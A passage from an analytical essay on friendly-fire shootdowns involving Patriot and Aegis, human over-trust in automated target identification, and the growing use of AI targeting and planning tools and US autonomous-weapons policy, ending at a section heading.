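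The Army admitted in a briefing, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft. One general described the crews' job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After the briefing, the Army added checks to the firing process, put situations like those of 2003 into its training, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley says it did not lengthen training by much. He argues that an undertrained crew cannot tell when to intervene, so the automated system it supervises is in practice fully automatic.

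The Defense Science Board also pointed out that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during a month in which Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly flights, a large share of even a very accurate classifier's alarms can be false. If it detected all nine missiles but mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, about four of its 13 alarms would be false.

| Real missiles | Friendly sorties | False alarms | Share of alarms that are friendly |
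|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 41,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 500 | 41,000 | 4.1 | 0.8% |

Trusting the system is reasonable in a raid of 500 missiles, which is closer to what Patriot's designers had in mind, but dangerous when real missiles are rare. There were two wrong engagements in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, but they made up 18% of the 11 engagements. A crew that knew only the rate per flight would have trusted each alarm far too much.

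### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off about seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, which Iranian military aircraft also used. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and several of them believed it was diving toward the ship.

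The ship's recorded data showed instead that the airliner was climbing and its transponder was sending a civilian code. The US Navy's inquiry concluded that an operator had probably left the IFF equipment pointed at the airport, where it could have picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. Once one person called out "F-14", others interpreted later information to fit. The inquiry suggested that stress and fixation on the expected attack had led the crew to distort the data without realising it.

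The naval analyst Steven Wills told the American Homefront Project (2025) that the crew thought they were watching a descending F-14, and that what people see on a screen "can sometimes be deceptive". The altitude on the screen was correct, but the main displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small screen.

Someone aboard Vincennes may also have been reading another aircraft's altitude. The cruiser and a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had each given the airliner a track number. When the data link matched the two tracks, it kept the frigate's number and later reassigned the cruiser's to a distant US Navy jet that was descending. Anyone aboard Vincennes who looked up the old number could then have received that jet's altitude. Investigators never established that this happened, but it would explain why crew members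 reported a descent that the system had not recorded for the airliner.

The captain of Vincennes had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He told the regional commander that he intended to engage, and the commander agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. The cruiser's radio warnings got no reply. Consulting the commander did not prevent the mistake, because he relied on the same false identification. The captain of Sides judged that the aircraft was no threat but did not press Vincennes to check again.

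People both identified the contact and decided to fire, so keeping the decision human was not enough to protect the airliner. An automatic rule to attack only low, fast contacts would have let it pass. A broader rule might still have led to an attack, just as Patriot's broad criteria later contributed to the loss of the Tornado. After the shootdown, the Navy began a research programme on how crews make tactical decisions under stress.

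### USS Gettysburg

By 2024, American ships and aircraft had far better links than the Patriot crew in Kuwait had. On 21 December, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier's aircraft had just attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with cruise missiles and drones. Shortly before midnight GMT, Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s that were returning to land on the carrier. One crew ejected before a missile hit their aircraft. The other crew evaded a missile that passed within about two aircraft lengths of them.

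The cruiser's captain commanded air and missile defence for the whole group, while an officer on the carrier controlled the fighters. Drawing on the Navy's redacted investigation, Shukla (2026) explains in *Anatomy of a Fratricide* that both worked under command by negation. Gettysburg's crew detected the two jets at 23:23 GMT. About a minute later, they announced that they were engaging a track and fired. About 40 seconds later, they fired at the trailing jet. The lead jet was down to 600 metres and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers, so the carrier had the information that could have saved it, but that information was not reaching the people deciding to shoot.

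Gettysburg's IFF equipment had malfunctioned an average of 11 times a day in the previous week. It had failed and needed resetting five times in the last five hours, and nobody reported this to the strike group's commanders. The faults could leave old signals on the display or stop the equipment from matching a reply to the right track. The ship had also lost Link 16 for about three hours that evening. Its crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and someone had labelled the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly", according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

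The other sources of information were also poor. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reported that the crew had to reduce radar coverage until just before the shots because a helicopter was landing on the cruiser, and that the early-warning aircraft overhead also had radar problems. Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Its crew had not taken part in planning the strike and had only a few printed slides, which left out the plan for the defending fighters. When commanders reassigned some returning strike aircraft to air defence, the captain was surprised enough to call his superiors.

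The veto also failed. The strike group's watch officer could have cancelled the engagement or ordered a ceasefire, but did neither for almost five minutes after the first report. Someone said on the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the cruiser's crew either did not hear or ignored calls to stop firing. A veto is hard to use within a minute, but people had more time to intervene as the crew fired a second missile and prepared to engage a third jet.

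Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators found the captain's decision wrong given the "totality of information" available to him, and blamed him most heavily. They also criticised crew members who had trusted the ship's technology too much or failed to voice concerns. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasises too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who approved the report, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the combined risk.

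The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025. It later found that the IFF problem was not confined to cruisers, spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, and began 15 training initiatives. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Aegis fired automatically. The captain decided to fire, based on a tactical picture that the machines and the rest of the strike group had not kept accurate.

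### When no reply means "hostile"

The four shootdowns involved different mixtures of human and machine decisions.

| Case | Who or what made the identification | Who or what decided to fire | Time available | What the network provided | Safeguard that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot's software | The battery crew, in self-defence | About a minute | A voice relay and no data link | IFF |
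| F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot's software, from a false track | Automatic mode, once a launcher was ready | Not public | No correction of the false track | Launchers on standby |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The ship's crew | The captain, with a superior's agreement | Under four minutes | Largely correct data under a confusing track number | Cross-checking by the crew and the superior |
| F/A-18, 2024 | The ship's crew, with faulty IFF | The captain, under command by negation | One to two minutes | An unreliable picture of friendly aircraft | IFF and the superior's veto |

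The 2003 F/A-18 shootdown is the clearest case of giving a machine too much control, because the system fired when the officer in charge had not meant it to. The Tornado shootdown is harder to classify. A person chose to fire, but the software had already misidentified the target as a missile, and the Army had trained the crew to trust the software. Aboard Vincennes, the crew acted on a mistaken assumption despite having accurate data. Gettysburg's crew also made mistakes, but reliable information on where the strike group's jets were would probably have prevented both shots.

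Psychologists call it *over-trust* when people rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. Patriot crews trusted their system's classification. Gettysburg's crew seems to have believed that IFF and Link 16 were working and assumed that a jet that sent no friendly identification was not friendly.

Suppose a crew thinks there is a 10% chance that a contact is a missile and a 90% chance that it is a friendly jet, and a missile never answers an IFF challenge. If only 1% of friendly jets fail to answer, silence raises the chance of a missile to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 92%. If half of friendly replies go missing, silence raises it only to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%. A watch officer who does not know that the IFF equipment keeps failing may therefore mistake weak evidence of an attack for strong evidence.

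Patriot's software also used the missing reply as one criterion for labelling the Tornado a missile, so a crew member who took the missing reply as confirmation of that label would have counted the same evidence twice.

Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, concludes that command by negation suits air defence only when the air picture is clear and the equipment works. When equipment has known faults, he would tighten central control and put airspace management and air defence under one authority. Combining those functions might well have helped, since the carrier's controllers were talking to the lead jet. Requiring permission for every shot is a weaker remedy, because the regional commander approved the Vincennes engagement and the strike group's watch officer was slow to stop the one by Gettysburg. A narrower rule might work better. A ship that loses IFF would have to report it and could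 not treat a missing reply as evidence of an attack until the fault was fixed.

### The engagements without an inquiry

Official inquiries examine the engagements that went wrong, so they show the harm from crews' trust in the system but not its contribution to the successes. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot had succeeded against eight of the nine ballistic missiles it engaged in 2003, and probably against the ninth. None of the nine missiles caused any damage or casualties. The crews in those engagements had presumably received much the same training in trusting the system as the crew that shot down the Tornado.

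The Houthis tried to attack US Navy forces in the Red Sea more than 200 times between October 2023 and the Gettysburg incident, according to a chart in the investigation reported by Air Force Times. The Navy has acknowledged no hit on an American warship, which suggests that rapid defence worked well overall. But this record also does not show how many attacks would have missed without any defence, or how often crews used an automatic mode.

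Accident reports also omit most near-misses. A naval specialist quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* said they happen "all the time". In February 2024, a German warship mistakenly fired on an American MQ-9 drone in the Red Sea but failed to bring it down. Hawley had also heard stories of Patriot close calls in 1991. If such cases are common, counting shootdowns underestimates how often crews and machines misidentify aircraft.

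People also shoot down friendly aircraft when no automated missile battery is involved. In April 1994, American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq after failures in command, communication and identification, according to Abraham's *Iran war*. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es by mistake in March 2026, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the incident suspected a crewed Kuwaiti fighter. On 4 December 2026, an American pilot ejected from an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary finding quoted in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*. Investigators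 have not published full explanations of the 2026 cases, so it is unclear whether software contributed. These incidents also cannot show whether people or machines make more mistakes, because nobody has published how many contacts each identified correctly.

Studying only friendly fire also leaves out the times when a defence should have fired and did not. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery covering the area had been running for about 100 hours, and a small timing error in its software had grown until the radar searched for the Scud in the wrong place. No track appeared, so the crew had nothing to engage. The two mistaken Patriot shots in 2003 killed three airmen. A stricter firing rule might have saved them, but if it had let one missile through to a crowded barracks, it could have led to more deaths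 than it prevented.

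## Which tactical decisions are AI systems being given now?

Patriot and Aegis apply criteria that engineers and crews wrote in advance. Newer military AI uses models trained on data, which can label an object that no rule describes or draft a plan that nobody listed beforehand. US forces already use such models in combat to find possible targets, and Ukrainian forces use them to steer drones through the last seconds of an attack. Attack-planning tools and uncrewed fighters are mostly still in trials.

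| Decision | Example | What the software settles | What a person approves | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and classifying targets | Maven Smart System | Which objects to mark, and a provisional label | Whether an object becomes a target | In use |
| Matching weapons to targets | Tools from the US Air Force's DASH experiments | Which weapons and aircraft to propose | Which proposal to carry out | Trials |
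| Moving and flying | Collaborative Combat Aircraft | Piloting commands and manoeuvres | The task and its limits | Flight tests, with production ordered |
| Releasing a weapon | Collaborative Combat Aircraft | The launch sequence after an order | The attack on a particular target | Test shots |
| Steering to the target | Ukrainian attack drones | The last part of the flight | Which object to attack | In use |

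### Finding and classifying targets

Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, puts satellite images, drone video and other reports on one map. Its computer-vision models mark objects such as vehicles. Staff can propose a marked object as a target, assign a weapon to it and send the proposal up for approval. NATO bought a version in 2025.

Bloomberg's Katrina Manson reported in 2024 that US Central Command had used Maven to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that February. Schuyler Moore, then the command's chief technology officer, told her that a person checked every step involving AI. According to figures Manson obtained from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, its soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Newer models are probably much better, so these averages are a poor guide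 to Maven's accuracy today. But a commander who delegates finding tanks to any such system still needs to know which weather conditions it works in.

Maven's main advantage is the number of images it can process. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University found in 2024 that the corps could use about 20 people for targeting work that had required more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. With so few people, nobody is likely to look closely at the parts of an image that the software left unmarked, so the software removes options much as a radar threshold does.

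If Maven loses its feeds, the map can keep showing the last marks it received. A missile launcher may have driven away since, so an approval becomes less reliable as the image it is based on gets older.

### Matching weapons to targets

The Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, is a series of US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas. Each gives software teams two weeks to build tools for part of the work of *air battle managers*, the officers who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. In DASH 2, held in July 2025, the tools had to choose the best available weapon for an already identified target. Six company teams and one military team watched crews work unaided, built their tools and then compared how crews did with and without the tools, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*.

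Major General Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that people produced three options in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. The software produced about 400 times as many options per minute, but a crew that needs only one good option would care more about the wait, which was about 120 times shorter.

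Claude added that some of the options would not have worked. The errors were subtle and so harder to catch. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said one tool had proposed an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud cover. The official release was more positive, describing the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and by the release's estimate, a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

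Both accounts could be right if the people also made many mistakes, and DASH 3 suggests that they did.

| Experiment | People without AI | AI tools | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, 2025 | Not published as a time | About seven times faster | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 3 options in 16 minutes | 10 options in 8 seconds | Similar to people, with one tool at 70% |
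| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | 50 to 60 minutes for one tasking | Five or six taskings in about the same time | Analysis continuing |

DASH 3 had American, Canadian and British operators and gave the tools the harder task of producing whole plans, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. The gap between 97% and 48% is large, but it is between the best tool and typical human performance, and Henley's Air Force account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, does not give the number of plans. The simulation also could not fully include weather, so organisers announced airfield closures and delays manually. The result therefore does not show whether the tools had stopped making the kind of mistake Claude described. One operator called some of the plans "about 80% solutions" that gave her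 crew a starting point.

Even if each plan has a 97% chance of being viable, independently of the others, a set of ten will contain at least one bad plan about 26% of the time. A bad plan may also rank near the top, because a plan that omits a necessary tanker aircraft looks quicker and cheaper than one that includes it.

In May 2026, the Air Force connected three kinds of tool for the first time, in an experiment called MASH. The first kind labelled possible targets, the second matched weapons or other means to them, and the third drafted plans. Different companies built the tools, and a program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all three are right only 73% of the time. Mistakes by the first tool are the most serious. If it labels a bus as a missile launcher, the other two can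 work correctly and still produce a plan to attack the bus.

The speed figure for MASH comes from one battle manager, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. He was comparing his team's work with its work a week earlier, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the experiments, pointed out that an air battle manager has no authority to carry out a space or cyber attack. The software still proposes such attacks, and the battle manager packages them for a general who has that authority. Officials seem to want the software to do more. In the U.S. Space Force's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, a colonel described the department as moving "beyond simple decision support systems", though this is an ambition for the software and does not give it any authority.

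At the latest DASH experiment, in July 2026, the organisers asked teams to automate "target action recommendations", according to Henley in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. A Space Force member led the crew, and the organisers changed the rules of engagement partway through. This is valuable to test because a plan that was lawful when the software drafted it may still be on screen after the rules have changed. Henley reports no error rates or times.

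The published figures all come from crews whose tools were working. A crew that handles six taskings an hour with the software but only one without it would lose most of its output if the connection failed. A headquarters that had cut its staff to match the faster pace would have no spare staff to make up the difference.

The US Army has similar plans for ground headquarters, and describes the command and control it wants as "adaptive and agentic". According to the defence writer Kris Osborn, its Pacific forces use generative AI to present mission analyses and threat scenarios to commanders, who then decide. Osborn offers no test results. He quotes David Jedynak of Curtiss-Wright, a company that sells the Army computing equipment, who suggests treating an AI system as a user with its own credentials. Credentials can enforce at least part of a limit on delegation by stopping an agent from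 opening a file or sending an order, but they cannot prevent it from sending a bad order that it is allowed to send.

### Moving and flying

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) are jet-powered drones that the US Air Force wants to fly alongside crewed fighters. In June 2026, the Air Force ordered production of two designs, the FQ-44 from Anduril and the FQ-42 from General Atomics. It hopes to buy more than 150 CCAs before the end of the decade. Test versions have a "Y" before these names.

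The operator of a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) gives it a task and software flies it, whereas an ordinary remote pilot steers the aircraft. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight with what Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, calls high-level directives. In an earlier General Atomics demonstration, the pilot of a parked F-35 connected to a different drone used a tablet to order manoeuvres and change the drone's coordinates, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*. Space War reported that Collins Aerospace, which makes flight software for the YFQ-42A, says its program generated the piloting commands for a four-hour mission while one person on the ground supervised.

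These are demonstrations, and the accounts of the last two rest on company statements. They show that one person can give orders to one drone. They provide much less evidence that a pilot can supervise several drones while flying a fighter under attack. To judge that, a commander would want to know how often and how quickly the operator had to step in.

An operator must also recognise a mistake before stepping in. The aviation website Avi-Go gives a second-hand account of a pilot who took over when an autonomous aircraft made an inappropriate turn, and redirected it to avoid a possible collision. The pilot complained that Air Force manuals do not teach operators to tell clever adaptation from malfunction. If a drone leaves its route because it has detected a missile that the pilot cannot see, for example, overriding the turn could get the drone destroyed.

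George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* notes that manufacturers and operators used different preset procedures for uncrewed aircraft that lost their link, which made the aircraft harder for air traffic controllers to predict. A fleet with two kinds of CCA could have the same problem in combat. If one design turned for home when jammed and the other carried on, a fighter pilot who lost both links would need to remember what each drone would do.

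### Releasing a weapon

Both CCA designs have now fired a live missile. The YFQ-44A went first, in July 2026. Anduril described the shot to Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, in roughly these steps:

1. The aircraft took off, and Anduril's Lattice software received a target track.
2. An operator ordered the aircraft to attack that target.
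3. The aircraft fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile.

The YFQ-42A followed in November, as DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reported, and both aircraft were due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December. Both US shots were at digital targets. Trevithick reports that in December 2025 a Turkish Kizilelma drone fired at a physical target drone, and an Australian MQ-28 hit one later that month. The Turkish and Australian tests are better evidence that the missile can hit its target. But in all of these shots, as in the US Navy's 2016 tests, nobody had to work out whether an unknown contact was hostile.

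The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". In the same release, General Dale White says CCAs can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are consistent if the pilot picks the target and the software only works out when and how to launch, as happened in July. They would be harder to reconcile if the parameters described a type of target in a block of airspace, much like an Aegis doctrine statement, because the software would then choose the individual aircraft to attack.

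The Air Force also says the operator keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times", but no radio link can guarantee this. Suppose the pilot orders an attack and an opponent jams the link three seconds before launch. The aircraft can carry out an order the pilot can no longer withdraw, or abandon an attack the pilot wanted. Either rule might be reasonable, but someone has to choose one before take-off.

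Ukrainian forces use *terminal guidance* on some of their small attack drones because Russian jamming often cuts the video and control links as a drone descends toward its target. The operator flies the drone to the area, picks out a vehicle or position on the video and locks the software onto it. The drone then steers itself for the last few hundred metres, with or without a link. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that such autonomy raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Her figures are estimates from wartime use, not a controlled trial, and they don't measure whether the targets were the right ones.

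A person identifies the target and decides to attack it, so the machine decides less than the phrase "drones that guide themselves" suggests. But the operator cannot call off the attack while the link is down. A drone flying at 25 metres a second takes 20 seconds to cover 500 metres, and if an ambulance stops beside the target in that time, the operator may not see it. The software may also lose the target behind smoke or trees and lock onto something that looks similar.

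The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would bring the American services' drone efforts under one headquarters, but it would decide less in a fight than its name suggests. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November 2026 gives it the mission of building and sustaining uncrewed forces, with a target of starting work by 1 October 2027. Its leaders want "service-like authorities", which usually means powers to buy equipment and train people. The memo says the defence secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not legislate. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, report that each service would also set up a component command under it.

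Commanders in the theatre keep their engagement authority. But a headquarters that buys drones for every service could influence the drones' default behaviour, including how they respond when a link fails, before any theatre commander receives them.

### The dispute over targeting in Iran

American forces used machine-learning tools in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, said one had "saved a lot of aircraft" (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). His statement is good evidence that the service used such tools in combat, but not of how many aircraft would have been lost without them.

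The political argument has focused on AI in targeting, and especially on a deadly strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran. By late March, the strike had drawn attention to the Pentagon's push to use AI to choose targets. AI was used elsewhere in the campaign, but that does not establish that it played a part in this strike. A model might have marked the building as military, staff might have taken it from an old target list without any AI, or a faster process might have left too little time for a check that would have revealed the school. Blaming "AI targeting" in all three cases would obscure whether to fix the model, the database or the time allowed for review.

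To tell the three explanations apart, investigators would need to know when the building entered the target list, which person or program put it there, how old the images were, and what the approving officer saw and for how long. A record that contained only the officer's approval would fit all three.

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They were concerned that AI is doing more of the work of identifying and recommending targets, leaving less time to intervene. Their warning therefore also applies to systems that do not fire weapons themselves.

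The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. None represented the Pentagon, so the officials who run the programmes did not answer the critics' argument at the hearing. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn's *Questions for Congress* (2026) still listed questions that legislators should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the safeguards against harm to civilians.

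Officials have usually answered such worries by saying that a human makes the final decision. Claude said this about DASH, and the Air Force says it about CCAs. Osborn describes it as the general view in the Army and the Pentagon. Critics do not dispute that a person approves each target, but they doubt that the approval still controls anything when proposals arrive quickly and the person has little else to base a decision on. The officials' answer does not address that doubt.

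### Approving many proposals quickly

A machine's proposal can influence the people reviewing it. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a July 2025 game at the US Army War College in which one team used Donovan, a military system running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The organisers discouraged the team from using it at first, and when they allowed it, the team immediately asked for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, which the players did not notice until about 30 minutes into the game. Even then, one player defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay". The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

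In the other exercise, Army strategists used AI software to draft American responses to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than the software's first recommendation, so they had not simply copied it. But they left out Taiwan, which was also missing from the software's output. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason beyond its training data. One omission by a 2024 model is far too little evidence for that, particularly as the scenario did not mention Taiwan and the human participants missed it too. Their evidence on how people treated the first plan is more useful, although they call it anecdotal.

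The accounts of the two exercises don't include measured review times or workloads. The half hour in the first exercise was how long the flaw went unnoticed, not how long anyone spent checking. Air Force researchers collected workload data in DASH 2, but the Department of War's release contains only a general conclusion that AI can speed up decisions while keeping people at the centre.

Probasco reported that the 18th Airborne Corps hoped eventually to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared these decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough time to identify a tank in an empty field, but not to find out who lives in a building.

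In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who looked at each solution for ten seconds would need almost 17 hours to review one tool's output. The software therefore has to rank the solutions and display a few, so the ranking formula rules out most of them before the officer looks.

An approval record does not show whether the officer's review improves the decisions. Suppose a tool makes 100 proposals, ten of which are bad. The hypothetical reviewers below differ in how many of the bad proposals they approve.

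| Reviewer | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved | Total rejected | Bad share of what is approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 30% | 11.5 | 3.4% |
| Hurried | 95% | 90% | 5.5 | 9.5% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 10% |

The hurried reviewer rejects five or six proposals in every hundred, but most of those are good, and the approved proposals are hardly safer than if nobody had reviewed them. The rejection rate might still reassure an inspector. Like the overloaded superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, this reviewer has little more than formal authority.

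Forces could measure this by inserting proposals with known faults into an exercise and counting how many the officers approve. The Air Force may be well placed to try it, because the July 2026 DASH already had software that assessed crews in real time with and without the companies' tools. The planted faults would have to be realistic, such as a weapon that cannot detect its target through cloud, because absurd ones would be too easy to spot.

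Checking only the difficult proposals would also save reviewers time, but they could miss errors because AI models sometimes fail at tasks that look easy. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, cites test results from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. One Anthropic model completed a 30-hour robotics task on all six attempts, then twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Nichols argues that commanders should qualify AI agents for particular military tasks, as they do with people, and take responsibility for all of the risk. His experience of commanding agents comes from a hobby project, but the test results support his case for keeping a record of how an agent performs on each task.

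Too little trust in AI can also do harm. The War Zone describes a test in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help, because he was convinced it would endanger him. In DASH 3, the best tool's plans were viable about twice as often as people's, so officers who replaced its plans with their own might well have made things worse.

Fast approval can be compatible with a real human decision if someone made that decision earlier. For example, a commander might spend a morning settling which vehicles crews may attack, in which area and until what time. Those limits are the decision that matters, and an officer who then confirms each match in five seconds is only checking that the software has applied them. But if the target is a building that nobody considered that morning, the officer has five seconds to decide whether to attack it.

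## Which decisions must stay with a person, and who answers for the rest?

American policy does not require an officer to approve each target. The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually call Directive 3000.09. It requires weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate".

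The government deliberately left open what level of human judgment is appropriate. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 American paper saying that the right level can differ between weapons, settings and functions within one weapon. A person can exercise that judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without controlling it manually. A commander could therefore comply by deciding in the morning to send an approved autonomous drone into a particular area and letting it choose its targets in the afternoon.

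### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An *autonomous* weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention. If an operator can watch it and stop an attack, it is also *operator-supervised*. Only a semi-autonomous weapon needs a person to select the target, so the US Air Force's promise that a person will release every weapon from its Collaborative Combat Aircraft is stricter than the directive.

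Both kinds must pass realistic tests against an opponent who adapts. Operators must be able to see the system's status and know how to switch its functions on and off, which the officer who accidentally launched a Patriot missile in 2003 apparently did not.

Most new autonomous weapons also need two rounds of senior approval. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree before formal development begins. The policy under secretary, the vice chairman and the under secretary for acquisition must then agree before the weapon enters service. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment can require a new review. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for an "urgent military need", but the department must notify Congress.

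Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. The ship's interceptors would be exempt when Aegis fires them automatically at the missile. The armed uncrewed aircraft nearby might be too, because the exemption covers networked defence. But if its designers let it keep choosing targets after losing its link, nobody could supervise it, and it would seem to need senior review.

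The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, cyber tools or systems that are not weapons. On an ordinary reading, it therefore excludes Maven's target labels and the planning tools from the DASH experiments. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive misses where the lethal decision will soon be made. The paper proposes extending the definition to any software that can select and engage targets by commanding other machines. This would cover a network program that assigned a target to a drone and ordered it to fire, but not one that only proposes targets for a person to approve, even if the person approves them in a hurry.

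NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive does not support this, since it defines weapons that choose their own targets and explains how to get them approved. The official may have been describing practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says there were no known reports that the United States had fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but notes that the Pentagon had not directly denied fielding one.

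### An overdue revision and a draft law

On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that "respect the chain of command". The deadline fell on 3 September, and three months later no revised directive appears to be public. The Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it, though it published the 2023 version and must tell the defence committees of Congress about any change within 30 days.

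Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week after the order, warning that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire. He also worried that an opponent might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident on an ally's territory, so that the ally would restrict American bases or flights. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the previous revision, told NOTUS that he was less concerned, because he trusts the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. But he wanted Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force.

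The Senate Armed Services Committee has drafted such a law as part of the annual defence bill. Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds detail. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would keep a register of failures and near-misses, which accident inquiries mostly leave out.

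The draft would bar AI from one decision, launching or detonating a nuclear weapon. It sets no similar rule for conventional weapons. It relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that systems work, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The Senate committee finished its draft on 10 June, five days after the House committee approved a version that leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion. In the summer of 2026 the Senate text was still a committee draft, and Liang considered its passage through Congress uncertain. It would bind the Pentagon only if both chambers agreed on the wording and the president signed it.

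### British, Australian and international wording

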